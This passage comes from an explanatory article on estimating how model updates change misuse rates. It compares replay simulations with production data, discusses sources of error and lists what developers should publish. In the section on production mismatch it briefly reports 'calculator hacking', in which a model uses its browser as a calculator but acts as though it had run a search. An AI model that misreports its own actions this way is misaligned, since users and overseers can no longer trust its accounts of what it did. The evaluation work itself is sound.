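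The effect ranges from a fall of 18.4, if the model caused none of the shift, to a rise of about 44, if it caused all of it. It is zero when s, the share of the shift the model caused, is 29 percent. Replaying only the first message of each conversation would remove the influence of earlier replies in that conversation, but people also learn from previous conversations.

Replay stops after one reply, so it leaves out how users adapt. It counts a refusal as a success even if the user would have rephrased the request and got an answer, as many do. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. A holdback includes users' reactions, so a developer that can run both designs could compare their results to estimate how much those reactions matter.

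### Mismatch with the production environment

The simulation can also be wrong. Running GPT-5.4 on prompts from two periods had shown the error from prompt shift alone. Williams and colleagues measured the mismatch with the production environment by comparing GPT-5.4's rate in replay on its own prompts with its rate in production, keeping the model and the source of the prompts the same.

The largest errors came mainly from mismatches between the test setup and production. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, but the production rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. The team suspects that its software for generating replies differed from the production system, and says it has since fixed this. Small technical differences can also affect refusals. Kadadekar's *A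 Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* reports that, in a local test, changing how a server groups requests altered 0.51 percent of safety labels and 0.14 percent of capability labels.

Past mismatches between replay and production can serve as benchmarks for the simulation's error, much as observed covariates do for unmeasured confounding. When models were replayed on their own prompts, the rate of violent wrongdoing differed from production by a factor of 1.35 for GPT-5, 1.33 for GPT-5.1 and 1.05 for GPT-5.2. If the simulation understated GPT-5.4's rate by a factor of 1.35, the true rate on GPT-5.2's prompts was 21.5 instead of 15.9, which is still 3.4 below GPT-5.2's production rate. The simulation would have to understate the rate by a factor of 1.57 to erase the fall. None of the earlier releases had a mismatch that large for violent wrongdoing,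 but GPT-5.1's harassment rate was 34.2 in replay and 70.4 in production, a factor of 2.1. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5.4 itself reduced violent answers, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

Developers still use the method. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour by the model, not misuse by customers.

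Outsiders can run replay on public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Ninety-five percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, and errors were much larger for behaviour that involves tools. The predictions are accurate enough to tell common problems from rare ones. But 100,000 prompts per model are too few to settle the violent-wrongdoing question, because a fall of 9.0 would have a standard error of about 6.4. An outsider also needs access to the old model, which developers often withdraw.

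### What a developer should publish

Outsiders currently get little of what they need. Like the test results for GPT-5, the main safety table in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 doesn't represent average traffic. To let others run the analyses described here, a developer should publish:

- the date of the update and who received it when, with a log of other changes to system prompts, filters, prices and products in the surrounding weeks;
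- daily counts of conversations and flagged replies for at least eight weeks on either side, in every misuse category, including those that the update did not target;
- separate counts of harmful requests and harmful answers;
- the same counts by account age, country, plan and product, as recorded before the release, with small groups merged to protect privacy;
- the share of flagged replies that came from the most active violators in an earlier period, and those accounts' share of traffic before and after the update;
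- the regression estimate, its standard error with allowance for similarities within days, the degrees of freedom, and each covariate's partial R² with the update and with misuse;
- the classifier's version and instructions, and its error rates against human labels in each period;
- the number of conversations missing from the logs in each period, and why;
- replay counts and sample sizes for both models on prompts from before and after the release, since the old model's answers to later prompts come closest to what the later users would have received without the update;
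- the benchmarks, placebo outcomes and main comparison that the developer chose before it saw the results.
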